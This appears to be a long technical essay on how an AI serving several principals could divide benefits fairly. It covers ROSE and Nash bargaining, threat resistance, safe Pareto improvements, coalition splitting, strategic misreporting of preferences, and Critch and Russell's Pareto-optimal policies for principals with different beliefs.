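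1. Suppose Bob can only cooperate, for (80, 20), or press a button that produces (59, 41). He can guarantee himself 41, and Alice gets at least 59 whatever he does. These amounts add up to 100, the largest total, so the result must be (59, 41).
2. Give Bob the buttons that destroy utility. By threat resistance, the result stays the same.
3. Add his other two original options. He could already produce (0, 41) by choosing (59, 41) and destroying 59 of Alice's utility, and (−60, 35) by destroying 119 of hers and 6 of his own. The new options are redundant, so the result stays the same.
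4. Take away all the buttons, which leaves the original problem. Bob has lost options, so he gets at most 41. He can still guarantee himself 41 by acting for himself, so he gets exactly that, and by efficiency Alice gets 59.

When both parties can act, one of them has the initiative. It commits to the action that leaves it with the most after paying the other just enough to respond in the way that maximises their total. The other party then proposes whatever creates the largest total overall, gives the first party the amount it would have had, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the results when each party has the initiative.

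The second step of the CoCo proof fails under this rule, because Bob can lose by gaining options. When Bob could only harm Alice and she had her button, the ROSE value was also 2.5 for Alice and 97.5 for Bob. Once Bob has his other options, Alice can get 59 if she has the initiative, because she can leave the button alone and pay him to cooperate. If Bob has the initiative, he gets 97.5. The average of the two cases is 30.75 for Alice and 69.25 for Bob. Diffractor proves that the general rule is efficient, continuous and threat-resistant and gives each party at least what it can guarantee itself, but has no fully satisfactory proof that it is the only such rule.

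ROSE also applies where payments are impossible, with the exchange rate on the frontier serving as an imaginary currency. At a ROSE point, both parties give up the same amount in this currency, measured from the best outcome each could get without pushing the other below its disagreement utility. For firms A and B, this gives A five ninths (0.556) of the machine time. A gives up 0.444 and B gives up 0.333, and these losses are equal in the imaginary currency because one unit of B's utility exchanges for 1.33 of A's at this point.

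Under ROSE, the disagreement point matters only if it limits what a party could ask for. The option of deleting A's records could halve A's share under Nash, but A's share would stay at 0.556 under ROSE. If B has its own system worth 0.5, however, A can't ask for more than three quarters of the time, and A's share under ROSE falls to 0.40, close to the 0.411 it gets under Nash.

Each party also does at least as well at a ROSE point as it would if a coin toss decided which of them got its favourite outcome. The Nash solution doesn't guarantee this. After the upgrade that hurt hospital Q, the Nash solution gave Q a utility of 0.7, while a coin toss would have given Q an expected utility of 0.85.

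### Where the ROSE value falls short

Bob has little reason to accept (59, 41), because he gets 41 without any agreement. The rule removes the reward for threats partly by giving Alice everything that cooperation adds.

A commenter illustrated the same problem with a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under ROSE, Alice pays one cent, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. The commenter suggests that the baker call her before baking. If she is certain to want the loaf, she can promise to pay $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. The agreement is more complicated if she doesn't know how much she will want the loaf. Principals who have already paid for an AI system are in the same position as the baker after baking, so principals would need to agree on terms before they invest.

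The answer also depends on how we describe the trade. If we describe it as a bargaining problem in which both parties must consent, ROSE splits the gain equally, as the other solutions do. For example, a seller who values an item at $5 would sell it for $9 to a buyer who values it at $13. The baker does badly because the trade was described so that he can act alone and Alice can only pay.

Threat resistance covers only harm that is the same whatever the victim does. Suppose Alice acquires a device that destroys 100 of Bob's utility, and none of hers, unless he cooperates. If she has the initiative, she can use it to get 80 without giving him anything. If Bob has the initiative, she still gets 59, so the ROSE value moves from (59, 41) to (69.5, 30.5). A device that destroyed a million would be no better for her. Conditional threats therefore still benefit the threatener under ROSE, but the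 gain depends on what she can obtain, whereas under CoCo it grows with the harm.

When payments are impossible, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE points, and Diffractor gives an example with three. The parties could bargain again over which one to use, and each round should narrow the dispute. But Diffractor admits that the disagreement points for these rounds are not clearly specified.

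Neither value extends easily to more than two parties. Shiran Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that the CoCo axioms become inconsistent if we add a mild condition on parties who contribute nothing. For ROSE, the obvious extension uses Shapley values, which give each party the average of what it adds when the parties join a group in random order. Diffractor found that this can leave a party with less than it could guarantee itself. In Diffractor's example, a bomb in a shared house counts as a party that loses 1 if it does not explode and nothing if it does. Its Shapley value is only slightly above −1, so the other parties don't compensate it enough for not exploding, and it explodes.

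The final version of ROSE solves this by giving every party a place in the order of initiative and averaging over all orders. However, Diffractor's proof that a solution always exists without payments does not apply to this version.

### Whether to count a threat made only to win concessions

One argument against counting Bob's threat is that he would regret making it if talks failed. He would willingly carry out a fallback of (0, 41), but he chose (−60, 35) only because he expected Alice to give in. Diffractor therefore takes seriously only fallbacks that a player would carry out willingly.

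One commenter, though partly persuaded, defends taking threats into account. The commenter argues that an agent is free to choose any policy, including one chosen for its effect on others. A driver in Chicken who commits to going straight may get the best result any policy could achieve, so the commenter sees nothing artificial about counting that commitment. The commenter would prefer a disagreement point that reflects what really happens when bargaining breaks down. But nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevents, so this would mean assuming that talks sometimes fail and basing the disagreement point on the results of those failures.

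A policy of never giving in to threats doesn't solve the problem either, because the parties may disagree about who is threatening whom. In the game of Chicken, each driver can regard the other's refusal to swerve as the threat, and if both refuse to give in, they crash.

Timing is probably decisive for an AI that serves both Alice and Bob, whether or not it is fair to reward power. If Bob has already bound himself to harm Alice unless he gets 97.5, an AI that ignores the threat will recommend (59, 41), Bob will refuse, and Alice will end up with −60. If Bob knows beforehand that the AI will ignore threats and that Alice will follow its advice, making a threat can't help him and could leave him 6 worse off. Principals who want a threat-resistant rule should therefore adopt it before any of them can make a binding threat.

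### Commitments that collide

In the cases so far, only one party has made a threat. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI systems that might each lock in a demand before knowing the other's. If one commits to demanding at least 50% of a resource and the other 70%, they can't agree. Each then carries out whatever it committed to do if they disagreed, which may include starting a conflict.

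Commitments can be flexible. For example, an AI might demand everything if it can prove that its opponent's program will eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. An AI might also stop receiving information about its opponent's commitments, to show that the opponent can't influence it by making an early demand. The opponent may do the same, which makes the two more likely to commit to incompatible demands.

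Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way to reduce the losses from incompatible demands without rewarding greedy ones. Suppose Alice demands 60 out of 100 and Bob thinks 50 is fair. Bob accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, so Alice can expect slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by demanding more than Bob thinks fair. Bob can still expect about 33, whereas if he always refused, both would get nothing.

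### What transparent agents can guarantee

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can read each other's code. In its main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

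Transparency alone doesn't prevent failure, because each principal must choose a program without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose each expects the other's program to demand the slot the other prefers, but to yield to a program that always demands the opposite slot. Given these beliefs, each principal does best by submitting a program that never yields, so no meeting is scheduled.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a procedure for renegotiation:

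1. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their original instructions.
2. If the result is inefficient, each program announces a set of improvements it would accept. The set may depend on the other program.
3. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both programs follow their original instructions.

A principal might worry that announcing concessions would weaken its position. The solution depends on the lowest payoff each principal gets in any efficient outcome, which in the example is 1 for both. The first program adds every outcome that gives the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal between 1 and 3. The second program does the reverse. The only outcome both programs add is (1, 1), so the assistants agree on slot 3.

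The first program's additions never give the second principal more than 1, so they create no reason for that principal to hold out for a better deal. If the first program had also added (2, 2), its opponent could have removed (3, 1) from its own set to get (2, 2). The sets need to be conditional because offering (1, 1) against some opponents could displace an outcome that was better for the first principal.

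DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each principal does at least as well by its own beliefs if its program makes these additions. When all of them do so, each gets at least its lowest efficient payoff. The beliefs don't have to be accurate, and the principals don't have to agree on a bargaining solution. The result does rest on several other assumptions:

- The agents know all the payoffs, can read one another's programs and cannot break their commitments.
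- They commit independently and at the same time.
- No principal expects others to respond less favourably because its program renegotiates or makes the additions described above.
- If the additions make no difference to a principal's expected utility, it includes them.
- If new outcomes in the overlap are at least as good for everyone as the one previously selected, the new selection is also at least as good for everyone.

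The third assumption is plausible because an opponent gains nothing by punishing additions that cannot hurt it. But an agent that wants a reputation for toughness might punish them anyway.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the result with two countries disputing a territory worth 100. Each expects to lose 50 in a war, so both would rather give up the whole territory than fight. The lowest efficient payoff is therefore zero, and renegotiation guarantees each country at least that much. Similarly, two sides that would each yield to any demand rather than be annihilated can avoid annihilation.

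The guarantee cannot be improved without stronger assumptions. If one country thinks the other will almost certainly concede, it may do best to insist on its own best outcome and offer the other only the minimum. The guarantee is useful mainly when conflict would be worse than complete surrender. It adds nothing for firms A and B, because the lowest efficient payoff for each is 0, the same as without an agreement.

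*A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops several of these assumptions. Its agents can make partial commitments over time, acquire new ways to commit, and bargain without being able to check each other's source code. It still assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, and it does not prove a comparable guarantee.

### Improvements without an agreed default

Parties may also disagree about what would happen without a deal. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss over who goes straight. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to avoid this problem. These are changes to a game that leave every party at least as well off as in the original game, however the parties would have played it. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives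 each country the territory with the same probability that it would have won the war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how to do this when the parties can't agree on the probabilities, in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. They replace each action with a token, such as a word on a piece of paper, and the parties commit to real actions and payments for each combination of tokens. In their version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives payoffs of (8, 0), but never would because swerving is always better.

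| First driver, second driver | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, straight | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Straight, swerve | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Swerve, straight | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Swerve, swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

For example, if the tokens are "straight" and "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first pays 3, which turns (8, 0) into (5, 3). If both tokens are "straight", the drivers choose at random between crashing and swerving, which gives them −2 on average.

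Each new payoff is half of the old one plus 2.5. Since this only shifts and rescales each driver's utility, the drivers have the same reasons to choose each token as they had to choose the action it replaces. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have swerved. A party that expects its threats to work can therefore accept the change without giving up any bargaining power.

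If the parties can't achieve such an improvement through payments to each other, they may be able to sell a contract to an outsider. In a symmetric version of Chicken without the option to concede, the drivers promise always to choose actions with a combined payoff of 6. If both tokens are "straight", they pay the contract's holder 24 and arrange payments so that each still ends up with −9. The drivers therefore still risk a bad result, but they gain the sale price whatever happens. If each driver would go straight one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds, to the buyer.

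Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods, except for these outside contracts, on random two-party games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per party. Improvements existed far more often with tokens and payments than with earlier methods, but there were often several, and the parties preferred different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat the choice among them as another bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. They find that payments tend to make this problem harder, because a payment allows one party to gain at the other's expense. Principals who use payments to avoid a dispute about threats may therefore still need a bargaining solution to divide what they save.

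## Deciding who bargains, over what, and on whose reports

A principal can improve its result without a threat by registering as two parties, changing which decisions the AI settles together, or misdescribing its own preferences. Each of these can change the outcome more than switching from the Nash solution to Kalai–Smorodinsky would, even though nobody's actual preferences have changed.

### Counting the principals

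Suppose three risk-neutral firms share the AI's time and get nothing without an agreement. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. Two of the firms then decide to negotiate as one party and divide whatever they win equally. The AI now gives each of the two parties half, so the paired firms get a quarter each. Each loses a twelfth of the AI's time, and the third firm gains a sixth. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same shares. Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox.

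A principal can also gain by splitting into several bargainers. When firms A and B bargain alone, A gets 67% of the AI's time. If A sets up two subsidiaries that each bargain for their own hours, the AI maximises x₁·x₂·√y, where x₁ and x₂ are the subsidiaries' shares and y is B's, and the subsidiaries together get 80%. With ten subsidiaries, A would get 95%. If B splits in two instead, and each half has B's square-root utility, B's total rises from 33% to 50%.

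The weighted-sum rule only partly protects against splitting. Under equal weights, A can't gain by splitting into two risk-neutral subsidiaries, because their utilities add up to A's. But B can raise its share from 25% to 50% by splitting in two, because its square-root utility makes two small shares count for more than one large share of the same total size.

Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. Under their version of the Nash solution, forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. It can benefit them when smaller groups can achieve something by themselves. They explain the paradox by the loss of "rights to talk", because parties who could each speak for themselves keep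 only one such right between them when they merge.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, makes this idea precise by interpreting the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. In his model, each coalition picks a member at random to draft a proposal, which needs the other members' approval. One coalition's proposal is then drawn at random, and the other coalitions accept or reject it. An earlier version gave every coalition the same chance of being drawn, but here the chance is proportional to the coalition's size, so nobody loses the right to talk by joining one.

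He tests the change on an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which two parties consider joining forces against a third. Each of the two can earn 1 alone. Together they can earn 2.5 if they have the same information, but only 2 if each has private information. The table gives the expected payoff for each of them.

| What the pair can earn without the third party | Bargaining separately | Joined, coalitions equally likely to propose | Joined, chances proportional to size |
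|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

Under the earlier version, joining pays only if the pair can produce something extra together. Under the new version it pays in both cases.

However, weighting groups by their size gives them a reason to recruit. Suppose two parties can produce 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1/2. If one of them teams up with a newcomer who contributes nothing, Vidal-Puga's formula gives the pair 2/3, of which the newcomer gets 1/12 and its partner 7/12. Vidal-Puga accepts this because he thinks a party who produces nothing may still have bargaining power. Developers should probably be more wary of such results, since a company can create subsidiaries much more cheaply than it can build data centres.

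### Where the weights come from

Bargaining weights remove the effect. If each of the three firms has a weight of 1/3 and the merged pair keeps a weight of 2/3, the pair's share of the time is two thirds and each member still gets a third. If B splits in two and each half takes half of B's weight, the halves together get the same share B had.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rely on this property when they apply the Nash solution to moral uncertainty. If a person counts one moral theory as two identical theories and divides her confidence between them, the result doesn't change, because g^α × g^β = g^(α + β) for any gain g.

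Someone still has to choose the weights, which amounts to deciding how many times each principal counts. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the solutions satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are exactly those we get by applying the ordinary Nash solution to copies of the two parties. For example, giving B twice A's weight has the same effect as including B twice.

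Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, use further axioms to narrow the choice to a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α, where c is the number of members and α is a constant of at least zero. The axioms do not determine α. The next table shows the effect of α when all parties are risk-neutral.

| α | Share of a merged pair facing one outsider | Each member's share | Share of a state nine times as populous as the other |
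|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

At α = 0 every group counts once, as states do in many international bodies, and groups lose by merging. At α = 1 every person counts once, and merging makes no difference. Above 1, groups gain by merging. Two states that plan to share an AI could reasonably disagree about whether α should be 0 or 1, and the larger one could end up with anything from half to 90% of the benefit. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that economists have no widely applicable account of how a group would divide a surplus when its subgroups have alternatives of their own.

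Models of negotiation do not clearly support giving larger groups more weight. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo study two groups that divide a fixed surplus and must each ratify the deal by an internal vote. A group's total share does not depend on its size, but it rises with the majority needed to ratify. A state that needs two thirds of its legislature would therefore do better than one that needs half, and a principal could strengthen its position by adopting stricter internal rules before the talks.

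The best source of weights depends on the project. Financial contributions suit a consortium of firms, and population may suit a public system. In either case, the developers should fix each principal's total weight before that principal can reorganise, and require any successors to share it.

### Settling decisions separately or together

The outcome also depends on how many decisions the AI settles at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman, Jenny, who is equally confident in two moral theories and must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. The first theory, a form of utilitarianism, slightly prefers killing one and strongly prefers reducing extinction risk. The second, common-sense morality, slightly prefers helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. Each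 cell gives the value to the first theory and then to the second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny takes the choices separately, each has two options on which the theories disagree. When gains are measured from each theory's worst outcome, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss for each choice. Each choice matters 19 times as much as the other according to one of the theories, but this doesn't affect the result because each bargaining problem includes only one choice. The two tosses make all four combinations equally likely, so each theory's expected value is 0.

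If she takes the choices together, she can let the two people die and give the money to reduce extinction risk. Each theory then gets its preferred option in the choice that matters more to it, but not in the other, and the payoffs are (9, 9). Each theory's worst payoff on the Pareto frontier is −10, so each gains 19 and the product of the gains is 361. The product for the two coin tosses is 100. The Nash solution is therefore (9, 9), which is better than the tosses for both theories.

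An AI that serves two firms for years will make thousands of decisions like these. If it applies the Nash solution to each separately, it will miss most opportunities to trade a concession on a minor issue for one on a major issue. But it can't list in advance every decision it will face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must give roughly the same answer for small problems as for large ones, and that any choice of problem size short of the largest seems arbitrary. This is one reason they tentatively prefer a weighted sum, which treats small and large problems alike as long as the issues are separable.

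Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, thinks the problem is practical and not an objection to bargaining in principle. In his example, a student has 40% confidence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours reducing poverty, and has to choose both a career and where to donate. Bargaining over each choice separately would split both 40–60, but someone who divides a career between two fields is unlikely to succeed in either. If the bargain covers both choices, the student might build a career in one cause and give most of the donations to the other. Plant points out that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts.

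An AI can get some of the benefit of bundling by bargaining once over a broad forecast of its future decisions, then applying the resulting weights of 1/gain to each decision. In Jenny's case both gains are 19, so the weights are equal. Killing one person would add 1 for the first theory and subtract 19 for the second, so the weighted sum is negative and the option is rejected. Reducing extinction risk adds 19 and subtracts 1, so the sum is positive and the option is accepted. The two separate decisions then produce the same (9, 9) as the joint one. The method depends on how accurate the forecast is, and the principals will have to decide how wrong it must be before they bargain again.

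Bundling can also hurt a principal. Suppose hospitals P and Q divide the AI's time, which is worth 1 in total, and either can block an agreement. The AI could also run a project worth 3 to P and nothing to Q. If they settle the two issues separately, each gets half of the time and P gets its project, so P ends up with 3.5 and Q with 0.5. If they settle them together, the AI maximises (3 + t)(1 − t), where t is P's share of the time. The best t is 0, so P ends up with 3 and Q with 1. Q gets all the time because it can block the whole agreement, including the project that only P values.

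P and Q would therefore disagree about the agenda. The AI can avoid this by treating the result of the separate settlements as the disagreement point for the bundle. The hospitals then stay at (3.5, 0.5), which is already Pareto-optimal. In Jenny's case the disagreement point becomes (0, 0), and the solution is still (9, 9).

### Misreported preferences

So far the AI has known every principal's utility function. In practice it has to ask the principals for their preferences, or infer them from behaviour that the principals can adjust. Firm B can benefit by misreporting its preferences. If it claims that its utility equals its share, 1 − x, the Nash solution gives it half of the time instead of a third. Its true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707, and A's falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

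B can't gain more by claiming to enjoy risk. If it reports a utility of (1 − x)², a coin toss for the whole system appears better for B than an equal division and no worse for A, so the AI tosses the coin. B's true utility is then 0.5, less than if it had told the truth.

When the firms divide a single good, B does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever A reports. Suppose A's share is x, B reports a utility of (1 − x)^r, where r is at most 1, and A reports some concave function u(x). At the Nash solution, u′(x)/u(x) = r/(1 − x), so a higher r always gives A a smaller share. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that both parties will therefore claim to be risk-neutral and get equal shares. All of the time is allocated, but the AI learns nothing about the principals' attitudes to risk and could have divided the time equally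 without asking.

With several goods the results are less simple. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two parties who divide several goods and can report any increasing, concave utility function. He showed that the equilibrium outcomes of this reporting game include those of a market in which both parties have the same budget, prices adjust until demand equals supply, and neither party can buy more of a good than exists. For example, if A values daytime hours three times as much as night hours and B has the opposite preference, equal prices lead A to buy the day and B to buy the night.

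Sobel's result holds for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, so strategic reports may lead to the same division whichever of the two rules a developer chooses. But the result covers only two parties, and it describes an equilibrium, in which each party's report is a best reply to the other's.

The egalitarian and weighted-sum rules are easier to exploit because they depend on the scale of a report as well as its shape. If B claims to benefit only a tenth as much as it really does, its share under the egalitarian rule rises from 38% to 90%. Under the sum rule, B can get everything by claiming to benefit twice as much as it really does. Scale invariance makes both lies useless, which is an argument for it even when the principals' gains are comparable in principle.

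Scale invariance does not protect against lies about the alternatives to agreement. If B falsely claims to own a system worth 0.5 to it, the Nash solution gives it 59% of the time, more than it gets by lying about its attitude to risk. An auditor can check whether the system exists, but nobody can directly inspect B's attitude to risk.

### What an AI can achieve when preferences are private

Roger Myerson's *Incentive compatibility and the bargaining problem* (1979) accounts for the incentive to lie when defining the bargaining problem. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting honestly when the others do. An incentive-compatible procedure can produce any outcome the parties could achieve by lying strategically in another procedure, because the AI can take their honest reports and apply the same lies for them. Developers can therefore consider only incentive-compatible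 procedures without ruling out any achievable outcome. The expected utilities these procedures can produce form a convex set, so a bargaining solution can pick a point from it.

Myerson used a version of the Nash solution that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1972 for parties with private information. Each possible version of a party, called a type, has its own factor in the product, equal to the type's gain raised to the power of its probability. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* explains, one of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms concerns splitting a type into two that share its probability. This is similar to how bargaining weights handle a principal that splits.

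Suppose B is equally likely to be risk-averse, with its usual square-root utility, or risk-neutral, and only B knows which. If the AI knew too, it would give B 33% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. If it simply asks, a risk-averse B will lie. But the AI can use B's dislike of gambles to make the lie unattractive:

1. It offers B a choice between a certain share s and a lottery that gives B all the time with probability m and none otherwise.
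2. A risk-neutral B values these options at s and m, so it picks the lottery if m is larger than s.
3. A risk-averse B values them at √s and m, so it has no reason to pretend to be risk-neutral if √s is at least m.
4. The best menu sets s = m². The product of A's expected gain and B's two weighted gains is then m·(1 − (m + m²)/2), which is highest at m = (√7 − 1)/3, or about 0.55.

B can therefore have 30% of the time for certain or a 55% chance of all of it. Ignoring B's report and always giving it 43% would also remove the reason to lie, but the product would be lower, at 0.303 instead of 0.316. Offering the choice leaves a risk-averse B with 30% instead of the 33% it would get if the AI knew its preferences, while a risk-neutral B does better than it would if the AI knew.

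In this example private information affects the division without wasting anything, but Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that waste is sometimes unavoidable. In their problem, a seller owns an item that a buyer may want, and each knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps the other's. If both parties take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

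For example, suppose A owns an hour on the AI and B wants to buy it, and each firm's valuation is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the firms' combined gain would average about 17 cents. The best possible procedure allows a sale only if B's valuation exceeds A's by at least 25 cents, which reduces the average gain to about 14 cents. This rules out 44% of the worthwhile sales, though they are the ones with the smallest gains. An AI therefore can't always achieve Pareto optimality when it has to rely on its principals' reports.

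In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that the waste can disappear if the parties start as joint owners with sufficiently equal shares. With two owners and the valuations above, each needs at least 21%. An owner with a middling share may end up buying or selling, so it has less reason to overstate or understate its valuation. Firms that want to share an AI efficiently may therefore do better to own its time jointly from the start than to let one firm own it and sell hours to the other.

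### Several parties training one model

The same incentives arise when several groups provide the feedback used to train a model. Zhong and colleagues proved guarantees for Nash objectives that assume honest answers. Cai and colleagues describe newer work that drops this assumption and treats training as a game in which each group may report strategically to influence the final model. They name two frameworks from 2025, RLHF Game and Dynamic Bayesian Game, that study truthful reporting and how to weight the groups' reports. A third from the same year, BIG, analyses how the parties influence one another strategically. Cai and colleagues see training a model for groups with conflicting preferences as a problem of incentive design as well as optimisation.

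Developers can't assume that groups will report their preferences honestly. Suppose three groups want a model's caution to be 2, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developers average their reports. Honest reports give 5, but the group that wants 4 can get exactly that by reporting 1. If the developers use the median instead, the result is 4, and no group can bring it closer to its own ideal by lying. But the median works only if the groups disagree along a single dimension, and it ignores how strongly each group feels.

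Payments allow a decision to reflect how strongly each party prefers an option. Under a rule that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed, each party reports what the options are worth to it in money, and pays for the loss that its report causes the others. Suppose the first version of a model is worth $3,000 more than the second to firm A and $2,000 more to firm B, while the second is worth $4,000 more than the first to firm C. The developers pick the first version because its supporters' combined benefit is larger. A pays $2,000, because without A the developers would have picked the second version, leaving B and C $2,000 better off in total. By the same reasoning, B pays $1,000 and C pays nothing. If C exaggerated its benefit to $6,000, it would get its version but pay $5,000 for something worth $4,000 to it.

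The rule assumes that the parties can pay and that money measures their utility, which is more plausible for firms than for members of the public. The developers also can't freely refund the money, because refunds that depend on the reports could restore the incentive to lie. And people may not recognise that honesty is in their interest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes an experiment in which bargainers kept shading their bids even though telling the truth was always their best strategy.

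A principal can also exploit the payment rule by registering as several parties. If C registers two subsidiaries and each claims a benefit of $6,000, the second version wins. Neither subsidiary has to pay, because the second version would still have won without its claim. The developers would therefore have to verify that the registered parties are independent before relying on payments to keep reports honest.

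## Acting for principals who hold different beliefs

Principals can disagree about what is likely to happen even when they report everything honestly. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case, and Critch and Russell use a simple example to show why fixed weights fail here.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. A whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it acts.

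An even split is worth 20 to each of them. Alternatively, the robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, so both prefer it to the even split. In effect, they are betting on the colour. If each were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each and both would prefer to split the cake.

No fixed weight leads the robot to carry out this bet. Let r be the weight on Alice's utility. Whichever colour the robot sees, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20.

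| Weight on Alice | What the robot does, whatever the colour | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

To carry out the bet, the robot would have to give Alice a weight of at least 2/3 after seeing red and at most 1/3 after seeing green. Using the colour to break ties doesn't help, because if Alice's weight r is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20.

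A fixed weight works if the robot applies it to complete plans before it sees the colour. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and the even split scores 20. The problem arises when the robot sees the colour and then maximises the same weighted sum again. If the principals share their beliefs, both procedures lead to equally good results, so an AI can apply the Nash solution once and keep the resulting weights. An AI whose principals hold different beliefs has to revise the weights along the way.

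### The model

Critch first proved how the weights must change in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and he and Russell later restated the result. They describe each principal's view of the AI's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. At each step, the AI receives an observation and chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state. A principal's POMDP contains its answers to four questions:

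- What states could the world be in, and how likely is each at the start?
- How likely is each next state, given the current state and the AI's action?
- How likely is the AI to make each observation in each state?
- How much utility does the principal get from each complete sequence of states?

The principals have to agree on which actions and observations are possible and on the number of steps, but they can disagree about everything else. In Critch's original version, for example, Alice and Bob disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, but this disagreement leads to the same bet.

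The AI follows one shared policy, and each principal uses its own probabilities to calculate that policy's expected utility. Pareto optimality is defined in terms of these expected utilities.

Critch and Russell also assume that the policy and the principals' priors (their beliefs when they create the AI) are common knowledge. Everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Each principal has therefore already considered the others' beliefs and decided not to change its own further.

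This is a demanding assumption. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior cannot disagree about the probability of an event once their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Alice and Bob's disagreement must therefore come from different priors. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch says different priors are realistic because people differ genetically and culturally. But he doubts that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement, because in his experience a longer conversation always uncovers a misunderstanding or a difference in information.

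If Alice suspects that Bob has seen a photograph of the cake, she should treat his confidence as evidence. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that she might accept a lower weight in return for his information. The theorem applies only to the disagreement that remains after such exchanges.

### Two principals as one decision problem

The proof combines the principals' decision problems into a single imaginary one. A hidden coin lands on Alice with probability w₁ and on Bob with probability w₂ = 1 − w₁. If it lands on Alice, the world works as she believes and the AI's payoff is her utility. If it lands on Bob, the world works as he believes and the payoff is his. The AI's expected payoff is then

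w₁·E₁[U₁] + w₂·E₂[U₂]

where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under Alice's and Bob's own beliefs. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum for some weights, so it is also a best policy in the imaginary problem. Critch and Russell call this the Mixture Lemma. The converse also holds if both weights are positive.

In the imaginary problem, the AI would use its observations to update its beliefs about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin landed on Alice is proportional to w₁ times the probability she gave to those observations. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, the odds become 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the AI gives it to Alice, as the bet requires.

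The main theorem extends this to any number of steps. After each history of observations and actions, a Pareto-optimal AI chooses the action a that maximises

w₁·P₁·E₁[U₁ | history, a] + w₂·P₂·E₂[U₂ | history, a]

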